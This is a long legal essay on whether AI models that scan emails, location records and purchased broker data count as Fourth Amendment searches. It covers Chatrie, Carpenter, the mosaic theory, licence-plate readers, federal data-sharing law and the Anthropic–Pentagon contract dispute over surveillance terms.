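In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the first step, the scan of the whole database, amounted to a general warrant. Only Justice Neil Gorsuch addressed the scan directly, writing that the government conducted a search when it "compelled Google to rummage through" Chatrie's data. On that view, the search began before any officer saw a record.

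The majority's reasoning supports both sides. The majority tied the search to the moment when officers got access to the data, which fits the human-observation test. But it also worried that the government had "a virtual panopticon", a reference to the imagined prison in which guards can watch any inmate at any time. It thought that officers' ability to pick out the few hours they wanted did not make the invasion any smaller.

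The Fifth Circuit's reasoning fits a language model better than it fits the Google filter it condemned, which compared coordinates and times. A model that reads every message processes what each one means, and could have reported on any of them if someone had worded the instruction differently.

### Is the model like a drug dog?

The Supreme Court has already approved one kind of scan that is supposed to reveal nothing but crime. In *United States v. Place* (1983), it said that a trained dog's sniff of luggage in a public place is not a search. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), it applied the same rule to a car that the police had lawfully stopped. The Court reasoned that the sniff reveals only whether illegal drugs are present, and that nobody has a legitimate interest in keeping those private.

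A model that reports only suspected crimes looks similar, because officials never see the lawful messages. The closest match is software that compares attachments with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, since possessing such an image is itself a crime.

Most messages about crime aren't contraband, though. "I'm going to kill him" could be a threat, a joke or a line from a novel, and the model can only estimate which. As the earlier arithmetic showed, when real threats are rare, most of the messages it flags could be harmless, so its reports would often expose lawful private writing.

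Dogs make mistakes too. *Has the Fourth Amendment Gone to the Dogs?* (2009) explains that when the Court decided *Place*, people assumed that dogs rarely erred and that when they did, they missed drugs, which helped the luggage's owner. By the time of *Caballes*, there was evidence that dogs were wrong surprisingly often, but the Court extended the rule anyway. So inaccuracy alone might not disqualify a model.

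A bigger difference is that a drug dog can do little besides detect drugs, whereas an official can give a model a new task, such as looking for unpaid taxes, in one sentence. In *Caballes* the Court distinguished the dog from the thermal imager in *Kyllo*, which could also reveal lawful activity inside a home. A model seems closer to the imager. The model also has to open every message, whereas the dog smells the air outside a closed bag.

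Even the rule for dogs has disputed limits. In February 2026, the law professor Sacharoff (2026) urged the Supreme Court to hear a case about whether having a dog sniff an apartment for drugs is a search.

*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues that scans of this kind could reduce intrusion overall if they named only people who had very probably committed a crime. Ordinary detective work puts many innocent people under suspicion, and an accurate scan could clear them without an officer looking into their lives. A guilty defendant would also struggle to argue that the scan was unreasonable if the police had seen nobody else's data. The argument is strong for an accurate filter aimed at murder, but it doesn't support using a model whose flags are mostly wrong. The article also accepts that people might object more if the crime were drug possession.

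### Harm without a reader

According to the strong form of the human-observation argument, a computer can't violate anyone's privacy until it reveals something to a person. The FISC's no-fly-list example is a good reason to doubt this, since an American could be kept off a flight even though no official had read anything.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* therefore prefers a weaker form, in which privacy is harmed only if the machine produces an observable result, whether or not a person took part. A ban on flying is such a result, but information that stays inside the system has no effect. The note points out that software already affects people without human involvement when it trades shares or removes posts from websites.

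This answers the FISC's example, but smaller effects are harder to deal with. Suppose a model reads the Ohio engineer's email and raises a risk score, and customs officers who see only that score become slightly more likely to open the engineer's suitcase. The weaker test would probably cover this, because the score has left the system, but the engineer would notice only a delay and have no way of knowing there was anything to challenge.

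### Summaries and silence

A summary can also expose the contents of an email that nobody opens. If an analyst reads in a model's summary that the engineer is divorced, short of money and about to visit Istanbul, the analyst knows the email's private details without having opened it.

Supporters of the human-observation test can accept this, because the test concerns information and the analyst has learned some. In *Kyllo*, the Supreme Court similarly rejected the argument that the police had merely drawn inferences from heat outside the house. The extent of the search is harder to determine. A summary that mentions the trip may draw on one email, while a finding of "no sign of drug use" gives the analyst information about all 10,000 emails in the mailbox.

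An agency can also learn from a missing name, as when the FBI already suspects the engineer and the model leaves the engineer off its list. Kerr compares most such cases to a dog that doesn't alert, which the Court has never treated as a search. That seems right for a phone that was nowhere near a robbery, but less right when the filter tests for something most people keep to themselves. Kerr's own theory allows for this, because whatever the results implicitly expose also counts.

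### Knowing that a machine is reading

People may also write differently if they know a machine reads everything. The engineer might not mention the divorce to a friend, even if no official would have seen the email. Posner's argument doesn't cover this loss, because it happens before there is anything to observe.

The usual reply is that people's fears about machine reading depend on what they think will happen next. Millions of people let software scan their mail for spam and don't seem to mind, presumably because they expect nothing worse than a lost message. If the government could convince people that a model would report only bomb plots, they might worry as little. But they would have to trust that nobody would change the model's instructions, and they couldn't check whether anyone had.

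Courts have also been reluctant to treat fear alone as an injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that political activists couldn't sue over an Army surveillance programme merely because its existence discouraged them from speaking. People who censor themselves may therefore struggle to get a court to hear their case. But the ruling was about who may sue, so it doesn't establish that surveillance is harmless when no person reads the results.

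### A million mailboxes and 20 names

Suppose the FBI requires an email company to run a model over a million Americans' mailboxes and list anyone who seems to be planning an attack. The model returns 20 names and quotes no emails. One of the 20 is a novelist writing about a bombing.

| Theory | What the government has searched |
|---|---|
| Human observation, strong form | Only what officials learned about people from the list |
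| Human observation, weaker form | The same, plus any mailbox whose contents the system acted on in an observable way |
| Kerr's filter setting | Whatever the instruction was set to reveal about anyone; Kerr reportedly exempts AI queries |
| Drug-dog cases | Nothing, but only if the list could reveal nothing except crimes |
| Fifth Circuit in *Smith* | All one million mailboxes |
| Gorsuch in *Chatrie* | All one million mailboxes, from the moment the company had to scan them |

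The drug-dog cases don't fit, because the list exposes the novelist's lawful writing. Under all the other theories, the government has searched something belonging to the 20. They differ mainly on whether it also searched anything belonging to the other 999,980.

Officials learn very little about the people left off the list. Suppose 25 of the million people scanned are planning an attack and the model finds ten of them. For someone left off the list, the scan lowers the estimated chance of being a plotter from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 67,000. Hardly any reasonable person would feel exposed by that change.

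Suppose the FBI instead asks for everyone who has never criticised the president in an email, and the model again returns 20 names. This time the list reveals that the other 999,980 people have each criticised the president. Kerr's focus on the setting explains why this second scan is so much broader. A count of the names would miss this difference, and the two scans would be equivalent under the Fifth Circuit's approach.

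The theories also lead to different remedies. Under *Smith*, a judge probably couldn't approve either scan, because no warrant can authorise a general search. Under the strong form of the human-observation test, the scan itself needs no warrant, and the law applies only to what officials learn from the list. If the FBI already lawfully held the mailboxes, *Smith* would be a weaker precedent, because it concerned records the government still had to get from a company.

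The strong form also sets no limit on how many questions an agency may ask. If the FBI asked the model a different question every day and got 20 names each time, it could identify up to 7,300 people in a year. The model would have read all one million mailboxes 365 times, but on this view the FBI would not have searched most of them.

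## Can adding up lawfully obtained facts amount to a search?

Under the mosaic theory, a series of police actions can amount to a search even if none of them would be a search on its own. Police can follow a car to a shop without a warrant, but they may need one to record everywhere it goes for a month, because a month of trips shows how somebody lives. In the leading cases, judges applied the theory to the data police obtained or opened, and did not treat a conclusion drawn from lawfully held data as a search in itself, although the theory looks well suited to AI models that build a profile from scattered records.

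### A month in a Jeep

The theory entered Fourth Amendment law in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Agents who suspected Antoine Jones of dealing cocaine attached a GPS device to his Jeep after their warrant had expired and recorded the Jeep's position around the clock for 28 days.

The government relied on *Knotts*, the beeper case. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that *Knotts* concerned a single journey. It reasoned that passers-by could see each of Jones's trips, but no stranger would have seen them all, so he hadn't exposed the whole month's movements to the public. A month of tracking also revealed things that no single trip did, such as what he did repeatedly and what he never did. For example, the judges said a woman's visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about her by itself, but a trip to a baby shop a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant.

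The idea of a mosaic comes from national security cases, where government lawyers argued that agencies could withhold harmless-looking documents because an enemy might piece them together.

When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority called the tracking a search because agents had physically attached a device to the Jeep. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also saw an invasion of privacy. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, accepted short-term monitoring on public streets but thought the tracking had become a search before the fourth week, and saw no need to say exactly when. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that even short-term monitoring can expose a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer. She also asked whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and habits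 more or less at will. Her opinion comes closest in *Jones* to treating the aggregation as the problem.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, objected that nobody had explained why four weeks of tracking was too long. He also asked how the rule would treat two days of tracking, or six months for a suspected terrorist.

### Looking back in time

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned records that already existed. Police investigating a string of robberies ordered phone companies to hand over records of which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The records gave his approximate location about 101 times a day. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of them was a search, and did not decide whether obtaining fewer days would be.

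Phone records let agents choose whom to follow after the fact, whereas with a GPS device they must choose before they start. The Court wrote that whoever the suspect turns out to be "has effectively been tailed every moment of every day".

The government also argued that the records were too imprecise to matter. Each one placed the phone only within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, so police had to infer that Carpenter was at a robbery. The Court replied that it had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search".

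*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) involved a situation closer to that of an agency with a large store of data. In 2020 a contractor flew planes over Baltimore in daylight and photographed about 90% of the city once a second. People appeared only as dots. After a shooting, armed robbery or similar crime, analysts used the stored images to trace the dots to and from the scene. They could compare these routes with data from street cameras and licence-plate readers. The police normally kept the images for 45 days.

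The city argued that its planes couldn't track anyone for long, since they landed at night and their images showed people only as unidentified dots. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, disagreed by eight votes to seven. Most people sleep at the same address every night, so an analyst could often find a person's dot again in the morning and use other records to work out whose it was. Because the programme let police deduce so much from people's movements, the court held that "accessing its data is a search" and that running the programme without a warrant was unconstitutional.

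The flights had stopped by then, and the city had deleted most of the images. But it kept some for prosecutions, and the judges refused to dismiss the case as moot partly because police could still use those images.

### Kerr's questions

Kerr published the best-known critique of the theory, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, a few months after *Jones*. Judges had traditionally asked whether each step the police took was, by itself, a search. Kerr argued that judges who consider the steps together must answer a series of questions that the *Jones* opinions left open.

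It is unclear which police steps a court should add together. Police might follow a suspect by car for three days, get a week of phone records and then watch the house with a camera. A judge would have to decide whether to count these together, and whether to include anything another police force did. The period to count over is just as uncertain, since a month's gap between two bouts of tracking might or might not mean the count starts again.

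The theory also leaves unclear when the search begins. If ten days of tracking is too much, an officer on the ninth day has done nothing wrong, but the tenth day might make the first nine unlawful too. In a case with 28 days of tracking, a judge could exclude all the evidence or only what police gathered from the tenth day on. Kerr also doubted that the usual rules for warrants would fit a search made of many separate steps and concluded that courts should drop the theory and let legislatures regulate new surveillance tools.

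*Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's 2025 book, calls the newer version of this critique thoughtful and sound but still defends the mosaic theory. It argues that forty seconds of government video of the area around someone's home hardly affects their privacy, while forty years of it plainly would, and that a court judging every second separately cannot recognise the difference. It accepts that protecting privacy here may mean giving up clear rules.

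Courts also draw somewhat arbitrary lines elsewhere. Police who arrest someone without a warrant generally have 48 hours to get a judge's finding of probable cause, though nobody thinks the 49th hour is different in kind. Slobogin proposed setting time limits by statute and requiring probable cause for more than 48 hours of tracking in total. That would settle duration for one method of surveillance, but lawmakers would still need to say how to combine several methods.

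Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues offered a more ambitious answer to Scalia in *When Enough Is Enough* (2014). They proposed deciding when tracking becomes a search by using machine learning research on how much software can infer from a given amount of location data. This bases the threshold on the harm that worried the judges in *Maynard*, but the threshold would move whenever the software improved. Tracking that was not a search in 2014 might be one in 2026 because a newer model could learn the same things from a tenth of the data. Police officers would struggle to know what the current threshold was.

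### Two hours in Virginia

In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court avoided most of these problems by holding that, for a phone's location, the amount of data doesn't matter. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have relied on property law, reasoning that the records amounted to Chatrie's own electronic diary.

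Six justices found that there had been a search, and the other three dissented. Alito and Justice Amy Coney Barrett said there had been no search. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent that said the Court should not have decided the case.

The records came from Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. One of the two big questions, according to Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), was whether a few hours of such data could be enough for a search, when *Carpenter* had involved seven days.

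The government wanted what the Court called a "grace period". It argued that two hours of movements reveal little, since a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why the person went. Kagan replied that one visit to an abortion clinic or a strip club can be private enough. The records police received at the second stage in this case included trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Police could also pick a place, such as a gun show or a political rally, and ask who had been there.

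Kagan argued more broadly that Fourth Amendment protection has never depended on how much officers find. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the case behind the modern privacy test, police recorded just 18 minutes of phone calls.

A footnote raises problems much like Kerr's. Under a six-hour limit, an officer might ask for data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., or federal and state investigators might each claim their own six hours. The Court saw these problems as a reason to reject any time limit.

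Gorsuch asked why two hours of digital tracking invades privacy when an officer could lawfully tail the same person for as long. The majority's reasoning suggests two differences. An officer has to pick a target beforehand and wait outside when the target goes indoors, while a phone goes indoors with its owner and its records reach back to before anyone was a suspect. These differences are a good reason to treat the two kinds of tracking differently, but they concern what the technology can do, and most of the reasoning would apply to two minutes of data as well as to two hours.

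Alito's dissent objected that *Carpenter* had distinguished brief tracking from a full record of someone's movements, and that two hours was surely brief. He also thought the Court had merely moved the difficult line. Bank records can show which clinics people visit and which causes they support, yet police can get them without a warrant. Companies now often run phone plans, maps, payments and shopping together and have reasons to combine the data, so it will be harder to say what kind of record police have obtained.

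The Fourth Circuit must now decide whether the search was reasonable at each of the warrant's three steps. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held that at least the last two steps were unlawful, because the warrant let officers choose whom to examine more closely without setting any criteria. The officers first asked for further data and account details on all 19 phones and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

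Chatrie may gain nothing from the decision, since the Fourth Circuit could still allow the evidence if the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants because it moved Location History onto users' devices in 2025. But many other companies still collect location data. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) cites Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep this data.

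### Is there anything left to add up?

Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* says the decision may be the "practical end" of the mosaic theory. It notes that courts had struggled to say how much data was too much, and that two hours of data is now enough.

For phone locations, the opinion supports this reading. If obtaining any of the data is a search, a defendant does not have to show that the pieces add up to something more. No justice used the word "mosaic". Kagan's statement that the Amendment applies regardless of "the quality or quantity of information" is also hard to reconcile with a theory that makes its application depend on quantity.

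But the *Chatrie* majority still thought two hours of data deserved protection largely because police could get at "all of a cell-phone user's movements". It considered everything the database would have let police see, whereas the judges in *Maynard* considered the month of movements that agents had actually recorded. The majority's reasoning keeps the idea behind the mosaic theory without requiring courts to measure how much data police collected.

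The Court also left *Knotts* in place, so following a car on a single trip along public roads still generally isn't a search. The theory still matters for cameras on public streets because, where one observation isn't a search, a defendant can win only by arguing that many observations together are one.

Lawyers disagree about how much the Court changed the law. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision narrow and says it mainly removed *Carpenter*'s time limit, while leaving open whether the government may buy similar data. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, rank it among the Court's most important Fourth Amendment rulings of this century. Kerr found it surprising and expansive, and said in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* that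 people may now have more constitutional privacy for what they do on their phones than for what they do at home.

### Four sightings a day

Automated licence-plate readers photograph passing cars and record the plate, place and time. Police can search these records for a particular car, much as they search phone records, but each photograph shows only what anyone standing by the road could have seen.

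Courts have mostly found no search. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough* (2024) reported a ruling that three sightings by Flock Safety's license plate cameras were too few to amount to a search. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio refused to exclude evidence from a warrantless query of license plate databases during an investigation of ten robberies. The judge called the issue a "close and difficult constitutional question".

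The largest challenge so far comes from Norfolk, Virginia, where two residents sued over the city's network of more than 170 cameras. A federal judge ruled for the city on 27 January 2026, according to *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk’s License Plate Reader* (2026) from the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represent the residents. The campaign site Ban Flock Cameras says the cameras captured the plaintiffs' cars 475 and 325 times in four months, and that the judge thought this too few to reconstruct all their movements.

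| Records | Locations per day | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Google Location History in *Chatrie* | About 720 | Search |
| Cell-tower records in *Carpenter* | About 101 | Search |
| Plate cameras in Norfolk | About 4 for one car and 3 for the other | No search; plaintiffs appealing |

The gap is wide, but a well-placed plate camera can reveal a lot. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts's highest court considered cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod. It found that there were too few to invade the defendant's privacy, but said that enough cameras in enough places would.

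In April, the Norfolk appeal was before the Fourth Circuit, the court that decided *Beautiful Struggle*, and outside groups filed a brief that NYU School of Law (2026) has published. *Chatrie* came five months after the trial judge's ruling in the Norfolk case. The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target* reports that some scholars and opponents of the cameras expect *Chatrie* to affect them. Flock Safety disagrees, noting in *What the Supreme Court’s Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* that the decision never mentions plate readers and that Location History followed people into their homes. That distinction is real, but it helps a city less if its cameras cover every route to a clinic.

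The number of photographs may also be a poor measure of how much they reveal. Suppose one driver in 50 attends Friday prayers at a mosque with a plate camera nearby. On any given Friday, the camera records 70% of those drivers and 5% of all others. If it records a car on four Fridays in a row, each sighting multiplies the odds that the driver attends by 14, taking them from 49 to 1 against to about 784 to 1 in favor.

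The calculation assumes that the four sightings are independent, so its result would be misleading if the driver worked next door to the mosque. A model could check for this by looking at whether the car also came on Mondays, or by looking up the driver's employer in another database. Four photographs are about as many as Norfolk's cameras took of one plaintiff's car in a day. A court that asked whether police could reconstruct all of the driver's movements would find that the photographs showed almost none of them, even though police had probably learned the driver's religion.

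*Maynard* offers more protection here because its reasoning depended on what a pattern reveals. Its judges were thinking of patterns that emerge over weeks, but the gynaecologist example involved only two observations.

### "An inference is not a search"

The Supreme Court's main statements on inference come from *Karo* and *Kyllo*. The dissenters in *Kyllo* argued that the agents had only measured heat outside the house and inferred the rest. The majority replied that *Karo* ruled out this defence, because the agents in that case also had to infer the can's location from the beeper's signal.

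A footnote in *Kyllo* limits the reply. If the dissenters meant only that "an inference is not a search", the majority wrote, "we certainly agree". Measuring the heat was the search. *Carpenter* applied the same principle when it rejected the argument that collecting vague phone records was excusable because police still had to interpret them.

So police can't defend an intrusive way of getting data by pointing out that they had to reason from it. But if they got the data lawfully, these cases don't make the reasoning a search. Suppose an agency holds the Ohio engineer's emails, public court papers from the divorce and plate records from outside the turbine maker's factory. From these, a model infers that the engineer is short of money and has access to secret designs. If the agency was entitled to hold and open each record, the *Kyllo* footnote suggests that the model's inference wasn't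 a further search.

Courts could still consider such models when they judge how police obtain data. The Court said in *Kyllo* that its rule must take account of more sophisticated systems already in use or in development. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* points out that machine learning can now draw sensitive facts from metadata, information about a communication other than its content, such as who contacted whom. A judge could require a warrant for a small set of records because a current model can be used to infer a great deal from it. The *Chatrie* majority similarly considered what Location History could reveal beyond the two hours police received.

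That wouldn't help with data the government already has. If police lawfully collected plate records in 2019, a better model invented later can't easily turn that collection into a search, because *Chatrie* repeats that a search is good or bad when it starts. A defendant would have to show that running the model was itself a new search.

*Beautiful Struggle* is the best support for that argument, since the Fourth Circuit held that police conducted a search when they accessed stored images, and stressed what they could deduce from them. The Second Circuit's view that a query of Section 702 data is a separate Fourth Amendment event also supports it. The two rulings suggest that asking a model for a profile of the engineer could be a search if the profile reveals much more than any one record. But Baltimore had collected its images without a warrant, and the Fourth Circuit condemned the programme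 as a whole. Neither court has extended its reasoning to a conclusion drawn from records that officials were free to open.

Such a rule would make some of Kerr's questions easier. Each request to a model happens at a definite time, and the model reads a definite set of records. A judge could exclude the profile, and evidence that police found because of it, without excluding every email or photograph. This works only if the agency keeps a log of what the model read.

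The hardest part would be deciding which conclusions count as searches. Detectives have always compared witness statements, phone bills and receipts, and nobody thinks they need a warrant each time they combine two documents. A court could limit the rule to broad profiles of a person's life, but it would then have to say how broad a profile must be. An analyst might also ask 40 narrow questions instead of one broad one, and a judge would have to decide whether to consider them together.

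## What if the government buys the data or merges its own files?

*Chatrie* concerned records that police made Google hand over. An agency can avoid having to compel a company by buying similar records from a data broker, or by combining files that other parts of the government already hold. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether buying such data can be a search. Federal privacy law restricts merging files but has broad exceptions, and in 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share much more data. In early 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its contracts after a dispute that was partly about AI analysis of bought data.

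### How a phone's location reaches an agency

Suppose the Ohio engineer installs a free weather app and gives it access to the phone's location. Whenever the app has room for an advert, it offers the space to many companies in an automated auction. The offer includes the phone's advertising ID, a number that advertisers use to recognise the device, and often its location. Some of the companies keep this data whether or not they buy the space. Brokers also pay app developers to include software that reports locations directly to them, then sell the records.

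The records don't include names, but where a phone is kept overnight can often reveal who owns it, as with the dots in Baltimore's aerial images. A model could try to identify the owner of every phone in the file and list those who had visited a divorce lawyer.

Officials use the term "commercially available information" for personal data that anyone, including a government agency, can buy. Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* lists the Defense Department among the agencies that have bought data from brokers. The NSA told Senator Wyden in 2023 that it bought records of internet connections, including some entirely within the United States.

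A panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence studied these purchases, and the director's office released its report in June 2023. The panel wrote that the data covered nearly everyone, and that agencies could once have obtained this kind of data only by targeting someone, if at all. It observed that billions of people now carried tracking devices in the form of smartphones, which no government could have made them do. The panel also thought the data was valuable for intelligence and didn't recommend a ban. It advised agencies to catalogue what they were buying and to write rules for the most sensitive kinds. The intelligence agencies adopted a common framework in 2024, but a later director can rewrite it.

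### Is buying a search?

The Defense Intelligence Agency set out the usual legal argument in a 2021 memo to Wyden's office. It did not read *Carpenter*, the 2018 phone records case, as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercially available data. The agency nevertheless added its own check at the query stage. It kept American phone locations in a separate database, which staff had received permission to search five times in two and a half years. The small number of permissions would be much weaker evidence of limited use if a single permission let an AI model read the whole database.

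The agency's position has some support in older law. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines in an adult bookshop had neither searched nor seized anything, since the shop offered them to any customer. A seller also hands over the data voluntarily. A 1986 statute generally stops phone and internet companies from giving the government their customers' records without legal process, but it doesn't cover most brokers.

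The comparison with a bookshop is weaker than it looks, because the magazines contained nothing about anyone's private life. After *Chatrie*, agencies can hardly argue that the engineer lost all privacy in the phone's movements by letting a company record them, or that a file covers too short a period to matter. But they can still argue that Google acted under a court order, whereas a broker sells willingly, and that the engineer agreed to share location data with the app. Gorsuch's property theory would be harder for them to answer, because if the records are the engineer's own papers, a broker's willingness to sell them doesn't show that the government may read them.

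If courts treated these purchases as searches, most bulk buying would probably have to stop, because no judge could approve a warrant for everybody's phone.

The government's best reply is that it would be odd to let a retailer or a hedge fund study the engineer's movements but bar an agency trying to stop an attack from doing so. The objection is serious, but not everyone can buy the data. Some brokers vet their customers, and since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted sales of bulk location data to buyers linked to China, Russia and several other countries. A retailer also can't arrest or deport anyone. Congress could remove this inconsistency by restricting sales to all buyers, but the main proposal, the bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act, is aimed at the government. ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check* explains that the bill would close the purchase route.

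### One government, many files

An agency may be able to get data from another agency instead of buying it. The Privacy Act's consent rule applies to disclosures between agencies, but it has a wide exception for "routine uses". A routine use must be compatible with the purpose the record was collected for, and the agency that holds the record must describe the use in the government's official journal at least 30 days in advance. A common routine use allows disclosure to law enforcement whenever a record suggests that someone has broken a law.

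The Act also reflects an older way of searching, because most of its rules apply to a "system of records", from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or an identifying number. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit held that an agency has such a system only if it actually retrieves records in this way, even if it could do so. An agency that only asked a model to find people who fit a description could therefore argue that it had no system of records.

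Congress came closer to regulating analysis itself in 1988. In 1977, federal officials had begun Project Match, which compared welfare rolls with the government's payroll to find employees who might be claiming benefits improperly. The payroll office had collected its records to pay people, but the comparison treated every employee on the list as a possible suspect.

Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, agencies need a written agreement before they compare records in this way. The agreement must state the purpose, the legal authority, the expected savings and how long the agencies will keep the results. A board inside each agency must approve it. Before officials cut someone's benefits because of a match, they must generally verify the information independently, tell the person and allow time for a reply.

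That last requirement suits AI models well. Social Security pays benefits to about 70 million people, so a model that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would put 70,000 people under suspicion. Independent checking would catch many of those mistakes before anyone lost a payment.

But the Act is narrow. It mainly covers comparisons meant to check eligibility for benefits or recover money, and comparisons of federal personnel and payroll files. It exempts matches for foreign counterintelligence and some law enforcement matches about named people. Because it applies to comparisons between separate systems, an agency that has lawfully combined two files might argue that later queries of the combined file are not matches.

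### The order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directed agency heads to give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records, and to remove internal rules that hindered sharing. It also sought data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order applied only as far as the law allowed, so it couldn't override the Privacy Act.

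The case for sharing data is strong where agencies pay out money. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that fraud cost the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. When Congress gave the Treasury temporary access to Social Security's full list of deaths, the Treasury prevented or recovered $31 million in improper payments in five months. People can also die when agencies fail to share information. Before the September 11 attacks, the CIA knew that one of the future hijackers had an American visa and did not promptly tell the FBI.

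Both examples involve a specific list or a specific suspect. The 2025 order went much further, and people soon sued over several projects that followed or accompanied it. Some of the lawsuits concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team the administration had set up to cut spending, and others concerned Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

| Records | Intended user | Interim rulings |
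|---|---|---|
| Social Security | DOGE | A trial judge limited access in April 2025; the Supreme Court lifted the limits in June |
| Treasury, Education Department and federal personnel | DOGE | The Fourth Circuit threw out a block on access in August 2025 |
| Taxpayers' addresses | ICE | A judge in Washington suspended the sharing in November 2025; the D.C. Circuit refused to block it in a separate case in February 2026 |
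| Medicaid | ICE | A judge in California blocked the sharing in August 2025, then allowed basic details such as addresses in December |
| Social Security data used to check citizenship | Homeland Security and state officials | A judge in Washington refused to suspend the system in November 2025 |

These rulings settled only what could happen while the cases continued, not whether any project was ultimately lawful. But they suggest that a specific statute matters more than the Privacy Act's general rule. The judge who suspended the sharing of taxpayers' addresses relied on the strict law that protects tax information. In the Medicaid case, the judge found that a statute clearly authorised ICE to obtain basic details, which helped the government.

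The Social Security case also shows how the purpose of data access can change. The government had defended DOGE's access as a way to find fraud and modernise old systems. In January 2026 it told the trial court that DOGE staff had shared data through an unapproved outside server. One of them had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to search state voter rolls for evidence of election fraud.

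### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

An agency that has bought or merged its data still needs a model to analyse it, and the company that supplies the model may set conditions. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

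That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the negotiations that followed but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He wrote that AI could assemble these scattered facts into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He believed such surveillance was legal only because the law hadn't caught up with the technology.

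Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

The Pentagon and Anthropic meant different things by "mass surveillance", so a ban could have restricted the Pentagon even if what it called mass surveillance was already illegal. Just Security explains that the government doesn't count its purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that the Pentagon specifically wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans. A promise to act lawfully would have permitted that analysis for as long as buying the data remained lawful.

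Anthropic's restrictions were also limited. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and Scott cites a New Yorker story suggesting that Anthropic accepted the use of its models on Section 702 data. Its terms might have stopped the government from using Claude on the engineer's purchased location history, but not on the engineer's email to Istanbul.

The Pentagon's other objection was about who should decide. Emil Michael, the official leading the talks, said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. Still, a commander could reasonably worry about depending on a supplier's permission. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company can't expect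 to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. That afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation.

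### The wording OpenAI accepted and changed

OpenAI signed its own agreement the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause allowing the Pentagon to use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". The agreement also barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", consistent with a list of existing laws and policies.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the word "private" would have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers available for analysis. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Michael to rework the contract. On 2 March OpenAI published new language that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI said the Pentagon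 had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

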